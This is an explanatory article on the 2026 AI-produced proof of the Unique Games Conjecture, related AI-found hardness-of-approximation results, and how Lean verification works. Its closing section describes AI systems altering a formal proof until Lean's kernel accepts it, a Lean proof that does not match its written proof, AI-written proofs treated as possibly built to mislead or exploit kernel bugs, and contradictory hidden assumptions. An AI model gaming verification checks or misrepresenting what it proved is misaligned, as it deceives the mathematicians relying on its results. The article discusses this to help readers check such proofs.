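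Huxiu describes OpenAI's 2-to-1 result as the stronger one. If "d-to-1" means "up to d", the 2-to-1 result implies the 4-to-1 theorem and all of Khot's other d-to-1 conjectures. The reduction described above would then give a result about independent sets in 4-colourable graphs instead of 8-colourable ones. But the 2-to-1 theorem adds nothing for colouring 3-colourable graphs with a constant number of colours, since the 4-to-1 theorem already rules out every constant.

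The paper by Fei and colleagues is a conventional written proof. OpenAI's Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture does not confirm the 2-to-1 or colouring results, because neither follows from the conjecture. OpenAI formalized only part of its release and warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." The 2-to-1 and colouring results therefore depend on the written proofs in their manuscripts.

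OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shares its most important tool, the theorem of Khot, Minzer and Safra on Grassmann graphs, with the work of Fei and colleagues. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of the release, reports that OpenAI's proof applies the theorem unchanged. Both proofs build a new construction around it, but for different purposes. Fei and colleagues switch to quadratic equations so that every constraint can hold. OpenAI's model found a nonlinear way to read labels from a larger alphabet, with added noise. The noise rarely changes the label when the players are honest, but it still causes a small fraction of the constraints to fail.

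## How does the 2026 proof of the conjecture work?

OpenAI's paper, *The Unique Games Theorem*, proves the conjecture by reducing 3-SAT to unique games. Its main theorem, as the abstract in the *OpenAI Math Collection* gives it, amounts to this:

> For all fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games over a fixed alphabet. It turns satisfiable formulas into games of value at least 1 − ε and unsatisfiable formulas into games of value at most δ.

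Because 3-SAT is NP-hard, this is Khot's conjecture. The upper limit of 1/2 doesn't weaken the result, since a reduction for small ε and δ also works for larger ones. "Deterministic" means that the reduction uses no randomness. With a randomized reduction, a fast algorithm for unique games would only give a randomized algorithm for 3-SAT.

According to Xie, the reduction produces games in which every label is a string of s bits, for some fixed s, and every constraint has the form v = u + c, where c is a fixed string and the addition is bit by bit modulo 2. With s = 3 and c = 101, for example, the label 011 at one end requires 110 at the other. These games are a binary counterpart of the linear equations modulo q described earlier.

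### The route from 3-SAT

Most of the reduction follows the proof of the 2-to-2 theorem. It first turns the formula into Håstad's linear equations modulo 2, each with three variables. It is NP-hard to tell whether nearly all of these equations can be satisfied at once or only about half. The reduction then builds a game in which one player gets k random equations, the other gets most of the same variables, and the referee sends both some random advice. Finally, it encodes the players' answers as tables, whose entries become the labels of the unique game.

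To analyse the tables, the proof uses the theorem of Khot, Minzer and Safra about sets that expand poorly in the Grassmann graph. Khot (2019), in *On the Proof of the 2-to-2 Games Conjecture*, writes that following the earlier proof requires understanding this kind of expansion. The new proof also uses a parallel repetition theorem by Dinur and Steurer in two places. It doesn't use Majority Is Stablest or sum-of-squares programs.

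The 2-to-2 proof reached a value of only 1/2 in the good case. In matrix form, its code uses an assignment s to label each ℓ × n matrix M with Ms. A step of the test changes the label half the time, and a unique constraint can't accept both the changed and the unchanged label.

Barak's blog post *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* reports that in a six-hour lecture on that proof, the completeness analysis took about two minutes and the soundness analysis took nearly all the rest. The 2026 proof reuses the difficult theorem behind the soundness analysis and changes the code so that the completeness analysis gives a value close to 1.

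### A label inside a longer string

Xie calls the new device a "latent alphabet gadget". It hides each label in a much longer string and uses a nonlinear map to read it.

Let V be the set of all strings of N bits, and let K be the set of those that are zero after the first ℓ bits. The map C turns any string in V into a string in K, which is the label. The gadget also includes a random noise string a, drawn from a fixed distribution on V. It has these properties:

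- Adding a string k from K to the input adds k to the output, so C(x + k) = C(x) + k.
- For a random x, adding the noise changes the output with probability at most p*, where p* can be as small as the proof needs.
- Every large enough family of linear functions on V detects the noise with probability at least 1/8.

A linear function here gives the parity of a fixed selection of the N bits, and a family of these functions detects the noise if at least one of them equals 1 at a. "Large enough" refers to the family's rank on K, which is the number of its functions that remain independent when all bits after the first ℓ are zero. The required rank depends on p* but not on ℓ, so the proof can fix the rank first and then choose ℓ. It needs this order because the theorem on Grassmann graphs works only when ℓ is large compared with the structure to be found.

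No linear map could combine these properties. If C were linear, C(x + a) would equal C(x) + C(a), so a given noise string a would change the label either for every x or for none. The ℓ bits of C's output would be linear functions with the highest possible rank on K. Together they would have to detect the noise with probability at least 1/8, and the label would change whenever they did, so p* could not be below 1/8.

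A three-bit example shows the effect of nonlinearity. Let the one-bit label be C(x, y, z) = x + yz modulo 2. Flipping x always flips the label, as the shift rule requires. Noise that flips both x and y changes the label only when z = 0, so its effect depends on the input. This noise still changes the label for half of all inputs, so the real construction must be more elaborate.

### How the map is built

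The proof builds C from a quadratic block with three inputs:

Q(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂).

The inputs come from a finite field with q = 2ᵈ elements, a number system in which adding any element to itself gives 0. For d = 1, the elements are single bits. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) add up to (1, 0, 1), and so do their outputs, Q(1, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 1) and Q(0, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 0). If Q were linear, Q(1, 0, 1) would therefore be (1, 0, 1), but it is (0, 1, 0).

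On any line through the origin, however, Q is additive. If two inputs are multiples sw and tw of the same vector w, then Q(sw + tw) = (s + t)²Q(w). The cross term 2st is 0 in this number system, so (s + t)² = s² + t² and the result is Q(sw) + Q(tw). Noise along one line can therefore include a correction that cancels the quadratic term. There are q² + q + 1 such lines, or 21 for q = 4, and the construction has a separate space of noise strings for each.

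The construction then combines these blocks recursively. At each level, a family of linear functions can lose some of the rank it needs to detect the noise. Xie reports that an equation characterizes when this happens and that a further argument bounds the loss at every level. The survey does not explain how the probability of a changed label falls from one level to the next.

### Why correct tables now pass

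A simplified version of the test shows how the gadget avoids the loss of one half. In this version, the matrices have N rows instead of ℓ, and the correct label of M is C(Ms) instead of Ms. A step from M to M + abᵀ, with a drawn from the new noise distribution, still adds a to the long string Ms half the time, but C usually returns the same label even then. The two labels are therefore equal with probability at least 1 − p*/2, so the test can check for equality. For p* = 0.001, a correct table passes at least 99.95 percent of the time.

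Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years, called the code "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and "not the long code, not the short code" in messages that Aaronson published the day after the release.

The long code of an n-bit answer has an entry for every yes/no function of the n bits. The short code keeps only the entries for low-degree polynomials. For n = 10, the long code has 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, while the short code of degree two has 2⁵⁶. The degree-two short code leads to the matrix graph used in the 2018 proof. Windows on Theory treats this graph as equivalent to the Grassmann graph.

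| Code | Entries for an n-bit answer | Probability that a correct table passes a one-to-one test |
|---|---|---|
| Long code | 2^(2ⁿ) | close to 1 |
| Matrices, as in the 2-to-2 proof | 2^(ℓn) | 1/2 |
| Three-dimensional arrays | 2^(ℓn²) | 3/4 |
| New code, in the simplified version | 2^(Nn) | at least 1 − p*/2 |

Barak, Kothari and Steurer had proposed the arrays in the third row, but these were too long to fit into the reduction. The new code keeps the matrices and changes the noise and how a label is read. The code's length is still a fixed power of the number of possible answers, because N doesn't depend on n.

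Moshkovitz thinks there may also be a proof based on the half-space code, which records only whether a·x is positive. She considers this code more natural.

### Making the constraints one-to-one

The shift rule C(x + k) = C(x) + k also provides the unique constraints. If two positions in a correct table differ by a shift k from K, their labels also differ by k, so one label determines the other. The proof merges all positions that differ by such shifts into a single vertex of the game, a technique called folding.

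Suppose the test compares two positions and accepts if their labels are equal. The first position has the label of vertex u plus 01, and the second has the label of vertex v plus 11. The test then accepts exactly when u + 01 = v + 11, which is the constraint v = u + 10. Each label of u allows exactly one label of v, as a unique game requires.

The two players' tables must also be consistent, although one player is missing some variables. The proof gives every position a key that stays the same when those variables are left out. It treats positions with the same key as the same vertex, so both players' tables use the same labels "without an additional consistency test", according to the manuscript as quoted by Xie. This step combines methods from earlier papers by Khot and Rishi Saket and by Minzer and Kai Zhe Zheng.

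### Recovering an assignment

As in earlier reductions, the soundness proof assumes that an unsatisfiable formula produces a game with a good labelling, and uses that labelling to give the two players a strategy that wins too often.

The requirement that linear functions detect the noise limits what the tables can look like. In the simplified version, a table of signs has a Fourier expansion with one term for every N × n matrix A. The columns of A define a family of linear functions on V. A step of the test multiplies the term for A by the probability that this family fails to detect the noise. That probability is at most 7/8 if the family's rank on K is large.

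Suppose the signs at the two ends of a random step differ in at most 1 of every 160 cases. The total weight of the expansion, measured by the squares of its coefficients, then falls by at most 1/80 when the step multiplies the terms in this way. The terms of large rank lose at least an eighth of their weight, so together they hold at most a tenth of the total. Xie gives the same proportion for the actual proof, where the noise forces 0.9 of the weight onto terms of bounded rank.

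In the 2018 matrix graph, a term of rank r belongs to the eigenvalue 2^(−r), so the terms of bounded rank are the components with the largest eigenvalues. These are the components that the theorem of Khot, Minzer and Safra can handle. The theorem applies unchanged and gives a zoomed part of the table where the labels follow a simple pattern.

One part of this kind isn't enough, because the players rely on the referee's random advice to find the same part, and that advice would almost never be useful if good parts were extremely rare. Xie quotes a note about this problem from OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning: "KMS just existence of one fiber, need union randomization argument". KMS stands for Khot, Minzer and Safra, and a fiber is one section of the table.

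The proof assumes, for contradiction, that good parts are rare and replaces the labels there with random ones. This changes little of the table, so the theorem still applies, and the altered table must have a good part. But random labels almost never follow a simple pattern on any large part, and there are few enough possible parts to rule them all out at once. Good parts therefore can't be rare.

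The advice is therefore useful with probability at least η·2^(−ℓr), where η, ℓ and r do not depend on k, the number of equations in the game. With invented values of η = 0.01, ℓ = 10 and r = 3, this bound is about one in 10¹¹. In the bad case, the players' best chance of winning shrinks towards 0 as k grows. For large enough k, a good labelling of the unique game would therefore let them win more often than is possible.

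### Known obstacles and the size of the game

Moshkovitz complained that the manuscript mentions a lot of previous work "without discussing why it can be used despite impossibility results". But the best-known obstacles apply to other proof strategies. Raz's counterexample rules out proofs that use repetition to widen the small gap for Max-Cut, whereas this proof starts from Håstad's equations, which already have a large gap. The matrix codes also avoid the weakness that the long code's two-bit test has on many-to-one games.

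The subexponential algorithm of Arora, Barak and Steurer applies to the new games, so if 3-SAT is as hard as researchers believe, the exponent in their size has to grow as ε shrinks. In OpenAI's reduction, both this exponent and the size of the alphabet grow like a tower of powers in 1/p*. A tower of four 2s equals 65,536, and a tower of five equals 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits. The exponent therefore grows far faster than the algorithm requires, but it is constant for any fixed p*, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time. Xie notes that the manuscript doesn't discuss the connection to the algorithm.

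### Attempts at a readable version

Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for usable completeness and soundness claims for the noise gadget, and it combined statements from all over the paper. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude for a better-written version of the proof. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) links to that version and asks why OpenAI hadn't done the same. On 24 October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts in *oai-math-revised* to help revise OpenAI's write-ups and complete their citations.

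The first proofs of results in this field are often difficult to follow. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) describes how its author gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem and Raz's proof of parallel repetition. Irit Dinur later found a combinatorial proof of the PCP theorem, which became the best-known example of an improved proof. OpenAI's Lean development of the Unique Games proof includes a Dinur-style proof of a PCP theorem.

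### Direct proofs for Max-Cut and other problems

OpenAI published several companion papers that prove the conjecture's main consequences without using the conjecture. They start from established results on PCPs and Label Cover. According to the abstracts and summary in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, they prove that these tasks are NP-hard:

- approximating Max-Cut within any fixed ratio above the Goemans–Williamson constant of about 0.878
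- approximating Vertex Cover within any fixed ratio below 2
- approximating Min-UnCut within any constant ratio
- approximating directed feedback vertex set within any constant ratio

The Max-Cut and Vertex Cover results hold even for simple graphs without weights.

In the directed feedback vertex set problem, the task is to delete as few vertices as possible from a graph whose edges are arrows so that no cycle remains. If the vertices are jobs and an arrow means that one job must come before another, the task is to drop as few jobs as possible so that the rest can be done in some order. A closely related problem is to delete the fewest arrows instead. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra's work on orderings had already ruled out constant approximation ratios for that version, assuming the conjecture.

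Once the conjecture is a theorem, most of these conclusions follow from it and older reductions. For Max-Cut, the 0.878 limit follows from the conjecture, the 2005 reduction of Khot, Kindler and colleagues, and the Majority Is Stablest theorem. The direct paper gives a second proof of the same limit, which an error in the new code would not affect. That paper may also be a better place to start for readers who only want to know why 0.878 is the limit, because its proof doesn't have to produce a unique game with a huge gap.

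The direct results don't make the conjecture redundant. Nobody knows how to derive it from the hardness of Max-Cut, since strong parallel repetition fails. The conjecture also has consequences that the four results above don't cover, such as the limits for Sparsest Cut with arbitrary demands and for Maximum Acyclic Subgraph.

Moshkovitz reports that the release also contains a direct proof for all CSPs, so Raghavendra's semidefinite threshold would no longer depend on the conjecture. OpenAI had prompted the model with a question about this threshold, and the conjecture came up as a subgoal.

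Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) rely on the same threshold in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*, which studies formulas with clauses of different lengths. Håstad had shown that 7/8 is the best possible ratio for clauses with exactly three variables. Brakensiek and colleagues used ChatGPT 6 Astra to show that the standard semidefinite relaxation has an integrality gap strictly below 7/8 when the maximum clause length is five or more. By Raghavendra's theorem, the conjecture and P ≠ NP then imply that no fast algorithm achieves a ratio of 7/8 for Max-SAT with clauses of all lengths. Their explicit bounds are 0.8742 for clauses of up to five variables and 0.8734 for clauses of up to nine. They still assume the conjecture because they knew of no independent verification of OpenAI's proof, but they note that with a proof, their result would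 depend only on P ≠ NP.

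## Which other hardness results have AI systems produced?

AI systems had been contributing to hardness of approximation for about a year before the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. At first, they improved known constants by searching for small graphs. By August 2026, a model had proved a hardness theorem that at least one leading specialist had doubted.

### Gadgets found by AlphaEvolve

A gadget is a small fixed structure that replaces one constraint of an old problem with several constraints of a new one. One example is the triangle that stood for each triple of objects in the first reduction to Max-Cut.

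In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) looked for gadgets for Max-k-Cut, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into k groups so that as many edges as possible run between different groups. They started from Håstad's linear equations modulo k, which have three variables each. It is NP-hard to tell whether nearly all the equations can hold at once or only about a fraction 1/k of them. The k groups stand for the k possible values of a variable. The gadget for an equation is a small graph that contains its three variables and some extra vertices.

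Suppose k = 4 and, to use invented numbers, the best placement of the extra vertices cuts 100 edges when the equation holds and 98 when it fails. If nearly all the equations can hold, the best cut has almost 100 edges per equation. If only a quarter can, it has at most about 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 98 = 98.5. Then no fast algorithm can have a ratio above 0.985 unless P equals NP. A gadget that loses a larger share of its edges when the equation fails gives a stronger bound.

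AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for such structures by having a language model write programs that build gadgets. A verifier scores the gadgets, and the model uses the earlier programs and their results to propose the next program. The verifier was the bottleneck because it had to check each gadget under every assignment of values to its vertices. The final gadgets have 14 vertices for k = 3 and 19 for k = 4, giving about 4.8 million and 275 billion assignments, respectively.

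Nagda and colleagues therefore had AlphaEvolve rewrite the verifier too. The new version ran about 10,000 times faster on the larger gadget, mainly because it skipped groups of assignments that could not affect the result. The fast verifier might have been correct only on its test examples, so people inspected the code. A slow program then checked every case for the final gadgets, and the theorems rely only on that check.

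For Max-4-Cut, the new gadget lowered the limit from 0.9883 to 0.987. For Max-3-Cut, it lowered the best gadget-based limit from 0.9853 to 0.9649, but a 2014 proof using a specially designed PCP had already reached 16/17, or about 0.941.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture supersedes both figures, as two small graphs show. In a graph of five vertices, all joined to one another, any split into four groups puts two vertices in the same group, so at most nine of the ten edges cross between groups. The semidefinite relaxation can give every edge a 15/16 probability of crossing. By Raghavendra's theorem, this gap rules out ratios above 0.9 ÷ 0.9375 = 0.96 for Max-4-Cut. For Max-3-Cut, four vertices all joined to one another give a true maximum of 5/6 and a relaxed value of 8/9, so the limit is at most 0.9375, slightly below 16/17. Graphs with a worse gap would lower these limits further.

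Raghavendra's theorem doesn't cover the travelling salesman problem, because the requirement that a tour visit every point is not a collection of local constraints. Nagda and colleagues also proved that, for distances that obey the triangle inequality, it is NP-hard to find a tour within a factor of 111/110 of the shortest. The previous bound was 117/116, and one of the early explicit bounds was 5381/5380. People did more of the work in this case, because they first had to split the correctness proof into parts so that a search over finite graphs could supply the missing part. The best known algorithm has a ratio just below 3/2, so the gap between about 1.009 and 1.5 remains open.

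Nagda and colleagues also studied how well fast algorithms can prove upper bounds on the largest cut of a random graph with four edges at every vertex. Dmitriy Kunisky and Xifan Yu conjectured that if some graph has eigenvalues as small as those of a random graph but an unusually large cut, no fast algorithm can usually prove a bound below the size of that cut. AlphaEvolve found such a graph with a cut containing 91.1 percent of the edges, up from 87.5 percent. It searched for the graph and the cut together, so it never had to compute a largest cut. In a separate argument worked out by people, Nagda and colleagues showed that a fast algorithm can prove a bound of 91.6 percent, down from 93.3 percent. If the conjecture is true, the best bound that a fast algorithm can usually prove lies between 91.1 and 91.6 percent.

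### The closest vector problem

A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The closest vector problem is to find the point of a given lattice nearest to a given target point. Peter van Emde Boas showed in 1981 that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard. By about 1998, researchers had proved that it is NP-hard even to find a lattice point whose distance from the target is within a factor of roughly n^(1/log log n) of the smallest possible, where n is the dimension. This factor eventually exceeds any constant but grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Nobody improved the result for more than 20 years.

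On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a factor of n^(1/400) is also NP-hard. An internal version of the Astra model found this and the other nine results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Finding all ten cost about $2,000 in tokens at the company's prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model afterwards formalized each argument in Lean.

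Proving hardness for a factor that is a fixed power of n had seemed out of reach because it requires a large gap. The natural route starts from Label Cover instances whose value in the bad case is below some power of 1/n. Parallel repetition needs a number of rounds proportional to log n to make the value that small, and the graph is then too large for a polynomial-time reduction. The unproven Sliding Scale Conjecture is that PCPs with such small errors nonetheless exist. Hair and Sahai (2025) still had to assume it to prove hardness for a polynomial factor in a related problem, finding the shortest non-zero vector of a lattice under certain non-Euclidean measures of length.

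According to Weisstein's *Closest Vector Problem*, OpenAI's proof reduces 3-SAT directly to the lattice problem, without the PCP theorem or any conjecture about games. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), Peikert, a specialist in lattice cryptography, explained that the method relies on Reed–Solomon codes, which encode a message as a list of a polynomial's values at many points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so two long lists of their values differ almost everywhere. The reduction encodes the whole formula as one such list and each clause as another, and adds constraints that connect them.

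The result is about the nearest codeword problem, where the task is to find the codeword in a binary code that differs from a given string of bits in the fewest places. The step from codes to lattices was already known. For example, take the code with codewords 000 and 111, and the lattice of all points in space whose three coordinates are all even or all odd. The string 110 differs from 111 in one place and from 000 in two, and the point (1, 1, 0) is at distance 1 from (1, 1, 1) and √2 from (0, 0, 0). Each distance is the square root of the number of differing places, so the factor of n^(1/200) proved for codes becomes n^(1/400) for lattices.

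The new factor is close to 1 at any realistic size. In a million dimensions it is about 1.035, and it reaches 2 only at n = 2⁴⁰⁰. If we ignore constants, the 1990s factor is larger until n exceeds e^(e^400). But the exponent 1/400 was easy to improve. Peikert reported that a language model raised it to 1/28 just by choosing better numbers in the same proof. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026), submitted on 11 August, gave an exponent just below 1/8.

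According to Peikert, within days of the announcement a Twitter user going by Mira had prompted models into proving hardness for every exponent below 1/2. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026) gives a proof of this bound. For codes, the manuscript proves hardness within a factor of n^(1−ε), which is almost the largest possible, since two different n-bit strings differ in between 1 and n places.

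For lattices, √n is a natural limit for hardness results. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2005 that at a factor of C√n, for some constant C, both "near" and "far" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. If the problem were NP-hard at that factor, every unsatisfiable formula would also have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. This would mean NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

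Peikert said that he had previously thought the result was probably false. He called the proof elegant and original, and neither he nor the specialists he asked had seen its main step before. The result doesn't directly affect cryptography, because lattice-based encryption relies on related problems with approximation factors such as n or n², which are above the √n limit. The best fast algorithms for those problems only achieve factors that are nearly exponential in n, so there is a large range of factors for which no proof of hardness or attack is known.

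### Parallel repetition for quantum games

Another of the ten results concerns the games between a referee and two players from which Label Cover comes. In the quantum version, the players still can't communicate, but they share entangled particles, and measuring these can coordinate their answers better than any ordinary strategy. Raz's theorem, which shows that the chance of winning falls exponentially with the number of rounds, doesn't cover such players. Yuen (2026) recounts in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he proved a weaker quantum version in 2016, in which the chance falls only as a power of the number of rounds. As an illustration, 1/√n takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 1 percent, while 0.99ⁿ takes about 460. OpenAI's model proved exponential decay for all two-player quantum games by building on Yuen's argument with tools from operator theory. A month earlier, Yuen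 had tried the problem on GPT 5.5 without much progress. He presumed the new proof was correct because of the Lean version, but complained that its central idea appeared deep in the write-up with no explanation of where it came from.

### Uniform Sparsest Cut and small-set expansion

The goal in the uniform version of Sparsest Cut is to divide a graph in two while cutting few edges for each pair of vertices separated. Suppose a single edge connects two groups of ten vertices, and every two vertices in the same group are also joined by an edge. Cutting the connecting edge separates 100 pairs, for a ratio of 0.01. Isolating a vertex that is not on the connecting edge cuts nine edges and separates only 19 pairs, for a ratio of about 0.47.

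Khot and Vishnoi showed that the Unique Games Conjecture rules out any constant approximation ratio, but only when the demands can be arbitrary. With arbitrary demands, a reduction can place demand only between entries of the same table, so a cut that leaves every table whole separates no demand. In the uniform version, every pair has equal demand, so if the original game has a bottleneck, an algorithm can cut there and get a good ratio whether or not a good labelling exists.

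Much less was therefore known about the uniform problem. *Constant Factor Lasserre Integrality Gaps for Graph Partitioning Problems* (2012) noted that no algorithm with a constant ratio was known, and that nobody had proved NP-hardness even for ratios very close to 1. The best algorithm, by Sanjeev Arora, Satish Rao and Umesh Vazirani, uses a semidefinite relaxation and has a ratio of about √(log n). The three conjectured that the relaxation's value was always within a constant factor of the optimum. Devanur, Khot and colleagues disproved this in *Integrality Gaps for Sparsest Cut and Minimum Linear Arrangement Problems*, using graphs on which the two differ by a factor that grows like log log n.

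The main reason to expect hardness was the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis of Raghavendra and Steurer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the hypothesis implies that for some constant c it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs of expansion at most φ from graphs of expansion at least c√φ. The expansion of a graph is the lowest expansion of any set with at most half of the vertices. If c = 1 and φ = 0.0001, the two values are 0.0001 and 0.01, which differ by a factor of 100. This factor grows without limit as φ shrinks. If every vertex of a graph has the same number of edges, expansion and the uniform ratio agree up to scaling and a factor of 2, so the hypothesis also rules out any constant ratio for uniform Sparsest Cut.

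"Uniform sparsest cut: hardness and semidefinite gaps", part of OpenAI's October release, addresses both the hardness of the problem and its semidefinite relaxation. The hypothesis implies that uniform Sparsest Cut is hard, but no reduction is known in the other direction, so proving the hardness by other means doesn't prove the hypothesis. An algorithm for Sparsest Cut may return a set of any size, while the hypothesis is about sets that contain a fixed tiny fraction of the vertices.

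The hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture but is not known to follow from it. It appears to be still open. No title in the *OpenAI Math Collection* mentions it, and OpenAI is unlikely to have left out a proof, which would have been a stronger result than the Unique Games Conjecture.

### Other results from 2026

The same collection lists several other hardness results. "The metric k-median approximation threshold and recovery" is about choosing k locations to minimize the total distance from all points to their nearest chosen location. "QMA-hardness of continuum Coulomb energy" concerns the quantum counterpart of NP-hardness. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that by 10 October, three proofs in the release had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs.

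Academics also obtained hardness results with the help of commercial models. Karthik C.S. and Minzer's work on Vertex Cover in hypergraphs and Brakensiek and colleagues' work on Max-SAT both relied on versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's main contribution to the field in 2026 was a fast algorithm for 3-SAT that independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

That refutation removed the basis for many older hardness results. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the example of Clique, the problem of finding a large set of vertices that are all joined to one another. ETH implied that solving Clique takes time exponential in the number of vertices. That lower bound is also false, because one can write Clique as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the number of vertices, and the new 3-SAT algorithms then solve it in subexponential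 time.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Barna Saha and two co-authors built on this disproof. Assuming a stronger form of ETH, they showed that finding the two points farthest apart takes roughly quadratic time when the dimension grows with the input. That assumption was disproved along with ETH in October, so their lower bound is also now unproven.

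| Result | Date | System | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-4-Cut: NP-hard above 0.987 | September 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Exhaustive computer check of the gadget, written proof of the rest |
| Max-3-Cut: NP-hard above 0.9649 (weaker than the known 16/17) | September 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Exhaustive computer check of the gadget, written proof of the rest |
| Travelling salesman: NP-hard below 111/110 | September 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Computer check of the gadget, written proof of the rest |
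| Closest vector: NP-hard within n^(1/400) | August 2026 | Internal version of Astra | Lean |
| Closest vector: NP-hard within n^(1/2−ε) | August 2026 | Unnamed models, according to Peikert | Written proof |
| Exponential parallel repetition for quantum games | August 2026 | Internal version of Astra | Lean |
| Vertex Cover with k ≥ 4 vertices per edge: NP-hard below k | 2026 | ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, with Karthik C.S. and Minzer | Written proof |
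| Max-SAT: no ratio of 7/8, given the conjecture and P ≠ NP | 2026 | ChatGPT 6 Astra, with Brakensiek and colleagues | Written proof |
| 2-to-1 games with perfect completeness, and colouring of 3-colourable graphs | October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Manuscripts |
| Uniform Sparsest Cut | October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Manuscript |

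## How can one check that such a proof is correct?

OpenAI released the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as a paper and as Lean code. A person has to follow the whole argument to judge the paper. A computer checks the argument in the Lean version, so a person has to read only what the theorem states and assumes.

### What Lean checks

People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs as short instructions, such as "simplify" or "use induction". Lean expands these into a complete chain of elementary inferences, and a separate program called the kernel checks every one. For example, if a step uses "if A, then B" to conclude B, the kernel checks that an earlier step established exactly A. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) states that the part of Lean that expands the instructions is untrusted by design. The kernel has to reject a wrong proof on its own, so it doesn't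 matter who wrote the proof or how confusing it is.

The kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A two-line Lean file states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The file still compiles because it contains only the statement and no proof.

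This mistake would do little harm, since the kernel would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

A reader also has to check the proof's assumptions. Nearly all mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. An author can add more, or write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A built-in command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on "sorry".

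The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the reader or exploit bugs. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group and recommends stricter checks for them.

Even a correct Lean proof does not show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, note that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so a person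 can still check one short statement. But mathematicians who want to reuse a step from *The Unique Games Theorem* can rely on the Lean proof only if they find that step in the code.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard's post, dated 12 November 2026, proposes four questions to ask before accepting that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four. In slightly different words, they are:

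1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The first question takes more work in some subjects than in others. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized in 2026, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully. The Unique Games Conjecture takes much less work, because its statement involves only finite graphs, permutations, fractions and polynomial-time computation.

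One also has to check that the Lean theorem is the paper's main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

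*GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the Lean theorems behind a claimed proof of P = NP are valid but do not imply P = NP. The code compiles, contains no "sorry" and uses only the standard axioms. However, the theorems concern a procedure that combines clues up to a fixed size, and on some unsolvable puzzles that procedure finishes without an answer.

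Answering the second question can require a lot of hardware. Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling them. He would not make any claims about the code until it compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him. He also recommends running such code in a sandbox, since an AI-written program could in theory delete the user's files.

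The third question is whether a trick makes the theorem look stronger than it is. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's chat server that contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem would be enough to do this. Lean can add assumptions declared earlier in a file to the theorems that follow. If one of them is 0 = 1, any statement can be proved from it, even though the line stating the theorem looks normal.

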